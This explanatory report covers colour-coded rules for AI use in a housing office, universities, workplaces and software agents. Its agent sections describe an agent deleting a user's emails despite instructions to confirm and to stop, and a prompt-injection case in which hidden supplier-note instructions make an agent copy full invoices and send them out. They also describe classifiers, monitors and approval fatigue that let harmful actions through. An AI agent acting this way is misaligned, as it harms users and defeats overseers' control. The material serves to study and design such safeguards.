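The evidence is strongest for using several independent raters. If the ratings of panels of eight and seven experts correlate at 0.89, a standard formula for pooled ratings (Spearman–Brown) implies that the ratings of two single experts would correlate at about 0.5, the averages of two pairs at about 0.67, and the averages of two groups of four at about 0.8. Adding a second rater therefore helps a good deal, while a third and fourth each help less.

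Colours are harder to average than scores, but the two officers in the table can compare their lists and discuss the 30 tasks on which they differ. At five minutes per task, this takes two and a half hours. They should each finish sorting before they compare, because otherwise the second officer may follow the first, as the appliedAI Institute's reviewers may have followed the models.

There is some evidence for putting worked examples beside each rule. Of the 78 employees in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues, 67 used the questionnaire on their own. They most often opened definitions and examples of classified systems. Links to the text of the law were the least useful. Only six people asked for an expert's contact details, although the group rated access to an expert very highly. But people can feel helped by an example and still choose the wrong class. Each employee also classified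 a different system, so the study couldn't show whether examples make people agree.

The Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 on high-risk systems also rely on examples, listing some from various sectors alongside general principles, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026). The examples haven't ended the arguments. Sixteen institutions that administer arbitration, a private alternative to going to court, objected that the draft could place duties on the wrong party, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* If a tribunal uses AI, it may be unclear whether the tribunal or the institution running the case has to comply.

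Examples probably help most in pairs, one on each side of a line. For the AI Act, the appliedAI Institute gives the example of shift-planning software, which might be low-risk if it works from expected customer numbers but could easily become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. The housing office could put "please send us your latest payslip" in green and "your claim will end unless we receive your payslip by Friday" in yellow. An officer who reads both can see that the deadline changes the colour.

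Detailed instructions don't guarantee agreement, and an office can't know in advance which part of its guidance people will use. Ledingham and colleagues cite a study in which three leading AI models rated tasks using identical instructions. The highest average rating was 3.6 times the lowest, and kappa between two of the models was 0.36. In their own tests with one model, removing the numerical bands from the instructions changed the scores 27 times as much as rerunning the same instructions did, while removing the descriptions of the bands made little difference.

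A written tie-breaker sets which consideration takes priority when two conflict. The office's gate for letters with deadlines is one, since it overrides a low error rate. The appliedAI Institute programmed a cruder one into its software, which gave a product the lower class whenever the models' votes tied. Such a rule makes the result repeatable, but so would a rule favouring the higher class. None of these studies compared people's agreement with and without a tie-breaker.

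A default for doubtful cases strongly affects how many cases fall in each category, though it may not affect agreement much. In appliedAI's sample, 18% of systems are high-risk if every unclear one is treated as low-risk, and 58% if every unclear one is treated as high-risk. If the two officers settle each dispute with the stricter colour, they have 40 green tasks, 35 yellow and 25 red, compared with 60, 25 and 15 if they use the more lenient colour. Canada's questionnaire has a lenient default for unknown answers. For a housing office the stricter colour is safer, provided that somebody looks at the tasks again later. Otherwise the office will keep doing reviews indefinitely only because two people once disagreed. A default also works only if officers notice that a case is doubtful, so it doesn't help when an officer is confident but wrong.

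Courts keep their decisions consistent partly by following earlier ones, and an office could do the same with a log of its own rulings. In September 2024, the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* listed 641 systems with their classifications under the AI Act. It is meant as a reference for anyone classifying a system and as a way to align companies with the authorities. There is no evidence yet that people who consult it agree more, and part of it is out of date because the 2023 analysis omits an exception in the final law for some systems in high-risk areas.

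Ratings can go out of date even when the rules stay the same. Ledingham and colleagues had earlier versions of two of their models score some of the tasks again. The older versions scored about 0.1 lower and ranked the roles differently, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.36 between old and new. Each entry in the log should therefore include the date, the version of the AI system and the reason for the colour. Without the reason, an officer can't tell whether an old ruling still applies, and may repeat a mistake for years.

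An office can test any of these remedies itself. For instance, it can have two officers sort 100 tasks, add examples to the rules, and then have the same officers sort 100 different tasks of the same kinds. With 100 tasks, a kappa of 0.52 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.66, so a rise of less than about 0.2 could be luck.

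## Whether people obey the colours

Two officers may agree that a letter is red and still both draft it with AI. People follow a colour either because they choose to or because someone has arranged the work so that they have to. Since 2023, universities have relied mostly on people choosing to comply, and several have now stopped using colours.

### The Leeds scheme

The University of Leeds introduced red, amber and green categories for AI use in student assessments in December 2023. The student newspaper, The Gryphon, reported that using AI in a red assessment would trigger the academic misconduct procedure (*University of Leeds publishes guidance on use of AI in assessments*, 2023).

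The rules are in the University of Leeds' *Categories of assessments*. Staff had to supervise every red assessment, such as an exam, a class test or a viva (an oral examination). Students could still use a spelling checker powered by AI, but not software that rewrote their sentences. In amber work, students could use AI to help in ways the tutor specified, such as debugging code or suggesting ideas. In green work, AI was part of the task, and students had to show that they could use it critically. In both amber and green work, they had to acknowledge using AI and keep copies of its output.

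Invigilators supervised red tasks but not amber ones. A student whose tutor allowed AI for ideas but not for sentences still wrote her essay at home, where nobody could see which she had asked it for.

On 8 July 2026 the University of Leeds' Senate approved a replacement, the *Academic Integrity and Assistance Policy*, which applies to coursework from the 2026/27 academic year. It treats AI as one form of "assistance", alongside feedback from classmates, friends and family. Students may use generative AI and other technologies unless the assessment brief says otherwise. They must acknowledge the help and may have to prove that the work is theirs, for example with earlier drafts or their AI prompts, according to the university's *Assistance with coursework for taught students*.

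The main change is that students may now assume AI is allowed unless the brief restricts it. Under the colours, they were supposed to assume that an assessment was red or amber unless AI was explicitly part of the task. A module leader can still ban AI from an essay, but students will write it unsupervised. Under the old rules, she would have had to supervise the essay or choose another colour.

The policy's stated principle is that assistance will normally be permitted. It gives no reason for dropping the colours, and the guidance for staff is on the university's intranet. Two Leeds academics, Nerantzi and Palfreyman, had criticised the colours in a personal capacity the previous November. They wrote in *From traffic lights to roundabouts* that amber had become a wide and inconsistent grey zone, that students often took green as permission to copy and paste, and that misconduct cases were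 still rising after three years. The rise is weak evidence against the colours, because AI use was rising too.

### Telling students and changing the task

Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, make the best-known case against traffic lights in universities. They distinguish discursive changes to an assessment, which only tell students what to do, from structural changes, which alter the task so that it works whether or not students follow instructions. Labelling an essay red is a discursive change, while having students write it in a supervised room is a structural one.

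Corbin and colleagues start from three assumptions behind giving a task a colour, which Carrigan (2026) sets out in *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*. Students have to understand how an abstract category applies to their specific work. They have to comply voluntarily, although they may gain by not complying. And staff have to be able to tell whether students complied, which Corbin and colleagues think is impossible because no reliable AI detector exists.

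If the third assumption fails, a teacher who marks a red take-home essay may unknowingly be assessing a chatbot's ability instead of the student's. Corbin and colleagues call this an "enforcement illusion". They compare the colours to traffic lights on roads without cameras or police, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities' AI safeguards promote 'enforcement illusion'* (2025). The rule may also penalise honest students, who compete for marks with classmates who ignored it.

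They propose assessing how students work as well as what they hand in, and linking tasks so that later ones build on earlier ones. Before starting a project, a student might defend her research plan aloud and answer questions she hasn't seen. A tutor might sign off each stage of laboratory work.

The argument applies to amber at Leeds but not to red, which was already structural. Coventry University's *Staff Guidance* likewise reserves red for examination conditions. In the housing benefit office, telling officers that arrears letters are yellow is discursive, while software that blocks each letter until a reviewer approves it is structural.

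### Why the AI Assessment Scale changed its colours

Schools and universities around the world have adopted the AI Assessment Scale, a five-level guide to AI use in assignments, from none to full use. The colours in its published version ran from red to green until 2024, when its four authors replaced them with pastels. One of them, Furze (2024), gave two main reasons in *AIAS*.

One problem was that the red-to-green order implied a ranking. Some readers might conclude that using AI for ideas was better than not using it, and that using it for the whole assignment was better still. The authors disagreed, since a teacher may have excellent reasons to exclude AI from a task.

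The other was that the colours suggested the scale could stop people from using AI. If a teacher allows AI for brainstorming but not for editing, she can't prove that a student stopped after brainstorming, so the rule relies on students' honesty. Furze thinks that allowing any AI use in effect allows all of it. Some people had converted the levels into permitted percentages of AI use, with 0% at the lowest level and 20% at the next.

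Pastel colours deal with the ranking, but they don't make it easier to prove that a student used AI, so a pastel "No AI" is as hard to enforce as a red one. Furze accepts this and says the scale was never meant for catching students. He says teachers should use it to discuss with students whether AI suits a task.

### The case for keeping the labels

Carrigan, who has run a large master's programme, thinks Corbin and colleagues overstate their case. If most students want to learn and to follow the rules, telling them the rules clearly helps them do both. Labels also help staff and students start talking about AI, and clear expectations let a university target its misconduct procedures better.

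He also doubts that structural assessment can work with large classes. A 20-minute oral examination for each of 300 students takes 100 hours, not counting the time to mark essays. Moving all assessment into exam halls has a different drawback. Igor Chirikov, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Kapoor in an interview for the university that supervised exams test only a narrow set of skills and leave out those that require long engagement with the material.

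British universities have taken different approaches. The University of Essex began phasing in a red, amber and green system in the spring term of 2026. Essex Students' Union's *Traffic Light System for Using Generative AI* explains that amber allows AI for planning but not for writing, and that every word of the final text must be the student's own. Furze says nobody can prove that a student has kept to this kind of boundary.

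The University of Bath adopted a traffic-light model in 2024/25 and is replacing it from 2026/27 with two "lanes", an approach that began at the University of Sydney. Closed assessments are invigilated and in person, to prevent AI use as far as possible rather than just forbid it, and all coursework is open to AI. Unlike Leeds, Bath has published its reasons. Bath's *The Two-Lane Approach to GenAI Assessment Categorisation* (2023), last updated in April 2026, says that the university wants to stop policing boundaries and make sure that assessments test what students are meant to learn.

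The University of Glasgow has also moved to two scenarios after feedback from staff and students, according to its *Incoming GenAI Guidance for Assessment in Academic Year 2026/2027*. The University of Reading has kept three categories, but its *AI in Assessment & Feedback* warns staff that a label alone is not enough and that they must state what students may and may not do.

### How many students comply

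An unenforced rule seems to influence most students. Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed students at Middlebury College in Vermont and analysed 634 responses. An explicit ban reduced the share who said they would use AI by 39 percentage points. In the same survey, 19.2% of students misunderstood the college's rules, so some will break a rule while thinking they are following it.

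In a 2026 survey of more than 6,000 students at seven British universities, 67% of those who used AI in their studies said they would not use it for any part of an assessment if told not to. Only 5.2% of habitual users admitted using it "most of the time" or "always" when they knew it was forbidden, according to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026). Several readers of the article commented that people who cheat may also lie in surveys.

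Chirikov and his colleagues tried to avoid that problem by asking indirectly. Their study, published in *Science* in May 2026, used answers from more than 95,000 students at 20 American public universities in the spring of 2024. At least 9% of AI users had cheated with it, with rates of 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Chirikov considers these figures conservative because students had to recognise that what they did was not allowed, and because AI use has grown since then.

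At the University of British Columbia, 28% of students admitted knowingly breaking AI rules, and students guessed that 55% of their peers did, according to UBC's *Navigating AI in the Classroom*. Either students underreport their own behaviour or they overestimate how many of their classmates break the rules. Overestimating would matter too, because someone who believes that most people break a rule has less reason to follow it.

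Evidence from behaviour is scarcer. In *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026), researchers logged keystrokes in an introductory programming course. Students pasted in more code after the course began to allow AI, which suggests that the earlier ban had restrained some of them. But the logs didn't show where pasted code came from, and the researchers inferred that much of it came from AI even under the ban. The new course had students explain their code in interviews, and they learned as much as students had under the ban.

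These results support Carrigan on whether instructions have any effect, but they don't show that a red label works for take-home essays. A degree is supposed to certify each student, and if one in ten essays breaks the rule, a marker can't tell which one. In a housing office, by contrast, a ban that halves secret AI use prevents about half the harm from that use, even if nobody can tell which letters are affected.

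### What makes people hide their use

In *Wording Matters* (2026), Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues collected 694 policy documents from 101 American universities, then interviewed 20 students and 20 teachers about the nine most common rules. Students' decisions depended on whether they expected to be caught and what they thought would happen if they were honest. One had taken a course that banned AI but had no apparent consequences for using it. Another had seen classmates break a ban and get better grades. A third pretended not to use AI, expecting teachers to think that students who disclosed it were lazy.

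The wording of a rule seemed to matter too. Rules that described undisclosed AI text as dishonest made some students hide their AI use, while a rule that held students responsible for errors in AI output encouraged them to check it. This is a reasonable hypothesis more than a finding, because the study had only 40 interviews and did not test different wording on different students. The housing office could still easily adopt the second kind of rule by telling officers that they are responsible for every mistake in a letter, however they drafted it, and that nobody will get into trouble for recording that they used AI.

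British policies often discourage that kind of openness. For the Higher Education Policy Institute study *What UK university AI policies actually do*, Illingworth (2026) looked for the policies of 163 institutions and found 96 publicly available. A keyword count classed 83 of them (86%) as education and support. Illingworth then read 19 closely and found the count misleading for 12, because they used words such as "learning" and "skills" but mainly enforced compliance. Loughborough's four steps, for instance, were to save AI outputs, write an acknowledgement, describe the use and reference it.

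None of the 19 policies said outright that the university trusted its students. Twelve offered what Illingworth calls conditional trust: students could use AI if they declared it, kept evidence and submitted to checks. Liverpool's guidance warned that a student who refused to declare how she had used AI might be hiding that the work wasn't hers. Seven policies sat mainly within misconduct rules, and six of those were about detection. Illingworth argues that students who feel watched are more likely to conceal what they do, and cites research in which universities with honour codes had lower rates of self-reported cheating. He coded all the policies himself and chose the 19 for variety, so these counts are not estimates for the whole country.

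Hauck (2026), in *From compliance to critical AI literacy*, adds that declaring every use of AI burdens some students more than others. A disabled student who depends on AI has far more to declare, and a student on a visa has more to lose from an accusation.

### Unapproved AI at work

There is less evidence about whether people follow AI rules at work than at university, and much of it comes from companies with something to sell. The most useful figures come from a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, summarised in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). The study found that 58% of employees regularly used AI at work, more often free public tools (70%) than tools from their employer (42%). It also found that 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

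The wording limits what these numbers can show. Using AI "in ways that contravene" a policy could mean anything from asking a public chatbot for a synonym to giving it a client's medical file. Hiding AI use isn't necessarily a breach, since an employee may hide permitted use to keep her manager from knowing how little time a report took.

Microsoft, which sells AI for offices, and LinkedIn reported in 2024, from a survey of 31,000 people, that 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. Doing so breaks no rule if the employer hasn't made one. IBM, which sells security services, reported in 2025 that one organisation in five had suffered a data breach because of unapproved AI, and that only 37% had policies to manage AI or detect such use.

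*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a review on critical infrastructure, cites Australian evidence that staff routinely share sensitive information with public AI tools. Samsung banned its staff from using generative AI in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

The housing office needs to know what share of arrears letters officers would secretly draft with AI under a ban, and none of these surveys measures that. The 44% is a share of people, so someone who broke a policy once counts the same as someone who breaks it every day.

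The office could survey its own staff in a way that protects them. Each officer secretly tosses a coin and answers "yes" if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she says truthfully whether she used AI for a red letter last month. Nobody can tell from a "yes" whether an officer broke the rule. If 600 of 1,000 officers say "yes", about 500 of those answers came from heads, so roughly 100 of the other 500 officers, or 20%, broke the rule. The 95% margin of error is about six percentage points. With only 100 officers it would be about 19 points, so small offices would have to pool their answers. The office would need a further question to find out how many letters were involved.

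### What each means of enforcement can reach

| Means | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking AI websites | Public chatbots on the office's network and laptops | An officer's own phone or laptop |
| Data-loss filter, which scans outgoing text | A pasted account number | A tenant's story retold without names or numbers |
| Required sign-off | A letter that nobody has approved | How the officer drafted it |
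| Logs | What staff enter into the approved tool | Every other tool |
| Supervised setting | Most AI use while somebody watches | Work that takes days |
| Declaration | AI use that people are willing to admit | AI use that they hide |
| Detector | Some AI text | Text that someone has edited or disguised |

Blocking a tool can lead staff to use it where the employer can't see. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, three participants got round workplace bans by using AI on their personal laptops. One described choosing between using it secretly and being slower than colleagues. A manager had knowingly ignored such use several times because the work seemed better. Supplying an approved tool gives staff less reason to do this, and the employer's logs will cover more of what they do.

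Supervision is the most thorough way to check whether people follow the rules, but it needs the most people. For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers barred some students from using AI. They put two proctors in each computer lab and recorded violations on seating charts, and still asked everyone afterwards which AI tools they had used.

Declarations of AI use take little effort but often give teachers little information. Teachers told Mehreen and colleagues that a sentence admitting AI use didn't tell them what the student had used it for. When students ask for permission in advance, the teacher gets more detail but also more work, particularly in a class of 200.

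Detectors are the riskiest means because they can flag honest students' work. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023. By the company's figures, it had flagged 26% of AI-written text and 9% of human text. If 200 of 1,000 essays were written by AI, that detector would flag 52 of them and 72 of the 800 honest ones, so more than half the students whose essays were flagged would be innocent. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of a set of essays by non-native English speakers. Chirikov says that newer detectors are better, but that services that disguise AI text are also improving. A teacher should therefore treat a flag as a reason to talk to the student, not as proof.

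Checking software can also create a data problem. *How to Write an AI Policy Worth Having* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a dispute over Turnitin, which most British universities use to check student work. York Students' Union spotted a proposed licence change that could have let the company train AI models on students' submissions. Turnitin says it doesn't use student work to train its AI assistant, and has postponed any change until at least September 2027. The University of Southampton is phasing out the service.

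Random questions would probably work better than a detector for the housing office. A supervisor picks one arrears letter in 20 at random and asks the officer to explain, with the file open, how she reached the amount and the decision. If an officer secretly drafts 50 letters with AI and would fail to explain such letters half the time, the supervisor has a 72% chance of catching her at least once (1 − 0.975^50). An officer who wrote the letter herself should find the questions easy. One who used AI but checked every figure will probably pass too, and although she broke the rule, she has done most of what a reviewer would have done.

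## Applying the colours to software agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, with tools such as a database, an email account or a payment system. It may take hundreds of actions to finish one task, so a single colour for the task is too broad. Employers can instead colour each action and use software that allows green actions, asks a person to approve yellow ones and blocks red ones. They can put this software between an agent and everything it tries to do, but they can't see what an officer types into a chatbot on her own phone.

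An agent's mistakes also reach people sooner. When a chatbot drafts a letter with the wrong appeal deadline, an officer still has to post it, whereas an agent can send the letter itself a second after writing it.

### A disputed charge

Suppose a customer complains that her broadband company has charged her £40 twice. The company gives the complaint to an agent and sets a rule for each action.

| Action | Rule | Reason |
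|---|---|---|
| Read her account | Allow | Reading changes nothing, and the agent can't open other customers' accounts |
| Draft a reply | Allow | Nobody outside the company sees a draft |
| Send the reply | Ask | The company can't take back an email |
| Issue a refund | Ask | The company may not get the money back |
| Close the account | Block | The customer would lose her connection |

The first rule depends on the limit that comes with it, because an agent that could open every account might put another customer's address in the reply.

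The order of the rules matters too. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a pattern in which software checks the block rules first, then the allow rules, and refers anything left over to a person. If the agent tries something nobody foresaw, such as changing the customer's tariff, it has to ask a person.

A rule may also need to cover the details of an action. Refunding £40 to the card used for the purchase is less risky than refunding £4,000 to a new one. *SABER*, a safety test for programming agents (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of resetting a database, which is routine during development but catastrophic on a live system.

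Writing "never close an account" in the agent's instructions doesn't block the action, just as a red label on a take-home essay doesn't block AI use. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. The company can rely on the block only if the account system refuses the agent's request to close an account.

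### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, and no more access than the person it works for has. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person who is accountable for it. IMDA prefers limits that software enforces to limits that exist only in the agent's instructions.

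A software agent should need a person's approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as making payments or sending messages. It should also need approval for unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, because nobody can list every strange action in advance. If nobody is available to approve an action, the agent should refuse it.

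IMDA wants organisations to audit their reviewers regularly by tracking how often the reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. Few rejections and fast decisions can be signs of automation bias or of a reliable agent. An organisation can find out which by planting a few dangerous requests, as the housing office did with wrong letters.

The framework includes case studies that companies supplied. One is from Dayos, a business software company that uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review the result.

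| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the person who made it, subject to later audits of a sample |
| 30% | Diagnosing failed connections between systems | Propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases to live systems | Nothing |

Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but doesn't say how often the agent gets a request wrong. It also counts access requests as fully reversible, which is doubtful. If the agent lets the wrong employee into a payroll folder, Dayos can remove her access the next day, but she will still know what her colleagues earn.

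Tencent's programming agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval. A user's permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) can be permanent for a project. This seems backwards, because a shell command can do far more damage than an edit. Tencent partly compensates by requiring new approval when a later command looks riskier than the one the user approved.

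OCBC, a Singapore bank, gives its agents much less freedom. They draft memos on where private clients' wealth came from, but they can't start work by themselves, and staff must approve every memo.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how the company used its model Claude to classify 998,481 randomly chosen actions by its customers' agents. Claude classified 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% as involving a person in some way. It classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

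If people had to approve only the irreversible actions, they would see about one action in 125. But nearly half the actions were in software engineering, and other work may well have a higher share of irreversible actions. If an agent settles a complaint in 20 actions and one of them is sending an email, 5% of its actions are irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound, because Anthropic found that Claude sometimes detected a person's involvement where there was none. Claude also saw each action separately, so we can't tell from the figures whether several reversible actions added up to something irreversible.

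People were less involved in harder work. Claude detected a person's involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from human-in-the-loop review towards supervisory oversight. Supervisory oversight suits programming, where people can test code before they release it, better than refunds, where a person might not interrupt until after the money has gone.

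### Why frequent prompts weaken review

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these figures don't show how often users approved out of habit.

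Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would, but that doesn't easily explain why they refused less often as the prompts accumulated.

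Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the file contains. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. A supplier that treats repeated approval as a sign of trust may therefore be giving its agent more freedom because its users are tired.

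Letting people set their own rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action individually. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

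The second group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent then asked about actions outside its task, they approved 133 of 199. Overall they blocked about 40% of such actions, compared with about 60% in the group that had set no rules. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, since everyone the agent asked in the second group let it call the airport to confirm a flight. The groups were also small, and Yan assigned some later participants to the rules group without randomising. Still, "ask" only postpones a decision, so a company that would always refuse an action should set it to "never", which stopped all 31 of the unwanted actions it covered.

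### Fewer and better-placed checks

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. The difference suggests that users read the plans, although they may just have more opinions about plans than about commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists approval of a whole plan among the ways to reduce interruptions. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) described the opposite approach, in which the user inspects the result after the agent finishes, as the dominant one. That approach doesn't work for actions such as sending an email, because the review comes after the email has gone out.

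The broadband company could replace its two prompts with a single one just before anything leaves the company. The reviewer would see both £40 charges, the proposed refund and the email together. She could then notice that the email promises £80 while the refund is for £40, a mismatch she might miss if she approved them an hour apart.

Another option is to have a second AI model decide which actions are dangerous. Claude Code's "auto mode" allows actions that only read information. It also allows edits to files within the project, because version control keeps the earlier versions and lets the user review the changes. A classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, and treats a chain of commands as one action. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

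In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

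Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, one of them dangerous. At these rates, the classifier would wrongly block about four harmless actions and have an 83% chance of stopping the dangerous one. A person who reviewed every action would have to answer 1,000 prompts. If she tired as the testers did, she would have about a 5% chance of stopping a dangerous action late in the session.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves and the flagged sessions may not be typical. Anthropic benefits commercially when its agent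 runs for longer without interruption, but the gap in the experiment is too large to dismiss for that reason.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, describes an engineer who checks every action by hand when he works on live systems. A manager at another of the companies doesn't let auto mode's classifier approve emails or chat messages to other people. The same agent can therefore have a classifier review most of its work and a person review the few actions that matter most.

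Classifiers of this kind vary in quality. When Yan used a model to sort tools by their descriptions, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have covered.

A spending limit can contain the loss from a mistake that nobody notices. The broadband company could let its agent issue refunds of up to £50 without asking. That would still allow 100 refunds of £49 in one night, or £4,900, so the company also needs a daily limit. With a daily limit of £1,000, wrong refunds can't cost more than that before somebody looks the next morning. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company among IMDA's case studies, similarly limits the agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and the hardware blocks anything outside the limits. But a ceiling on the total wouldn't prevent two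 employees from receiving each other's pay.

### Making an action reversible

Reversibility is partly a matter of design, so a company can sometimes change an action's colour by changing how the action works.

| Action | Change | New rule | Who might notice a mistake in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the reply | Hold it for an hour | Allow | Only a member of staff who reads the held emails |
| Issue a refund | Hold it until 5 p.m. | Allow up to £50 | Only a member of staff who checks the list |
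| Close the account | Suspend it for 30 days and keep the data | Ask | The customer, when her connection stops |

Whether the change is worth making depends on the last column. If nobody reads the held emails, holding them only delays the company's mistakes by an hour. Holding refunds also helps only if somebody checks them, because a customer who receives too much has little reason to mention it. Suspending the account is a better safeguard because the customer will almost certainly complain if it was a mistake. But a person should still approve the suspension, because the customer would have no broadband until the company restored it.

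*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether the user can recover from an action. A reviewer could then spend more time on emails that go out immediately and less on those the company will hold before sending.

An agent can also try an action somewhere it can do no harm. Singapore's GovTech agency lets its developers run programming agents in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, where some commands need no approval. *CASEL* (2026) proposes a system that estimates how likely an action is to be wrong and how much harm it would do, and considers whether it can be reversed. The system can then run the action, ask for approval, check the action further, try it in a sandbox, ask the user what she meant or drop it. For the disputed charge, asking the customer which payment she means may be more useful than asking a reviewer to approve a guess.

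### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Colouring each action separately can miss harm that comes from combining them. Suppose the broadband agent is allowed to do two routine things: change a customer's email address and send a copy of her bill to the address on file. If a stranger requests the change in her name, the two actions together send her bill to the stranger.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so a reviewer who sees only that request has no reason to refuse.

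The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and varied what the approval screen showed.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
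| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last drop, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be due to chance. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 harmful requests whether or not they were told the combined effect. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because harmful requests are much rarer at work and so easier to miss.

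Agents also fail to combine facts. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 600 office tasks in which every page was harmless by itself. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page says the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C, and another says the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. General-purpose models from the open-weight and flagship groups completed the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. When the user stated the conflict in one sentence, the range fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%.

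The proprietary models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, made harmful bookings in at most 3.6% of runs. However, three of the five configurations that Zhou and colleagues tested finished only 24% to 66% of the tasks in which the booking was safe. A company that adopted one of these three would avoid most harmful bookings but would have to make many of the safe ones itself.

Software can help assess how an agent's actions combine. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where the contents of each file came from and compares every proposed action with the user's original instruction. When the monitor could block actions, one agent's harmful runs fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104. The monitor detected 86% of harmful combinations when it had a complete record of the agent's actions, but 64% when part of the record was missing.

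The broadband company can use a simpler rule for its own case. For a week after a customer's email address changes, the agent must ask a person before it sends personal information to the new address, and the prompt must show that the address is new.
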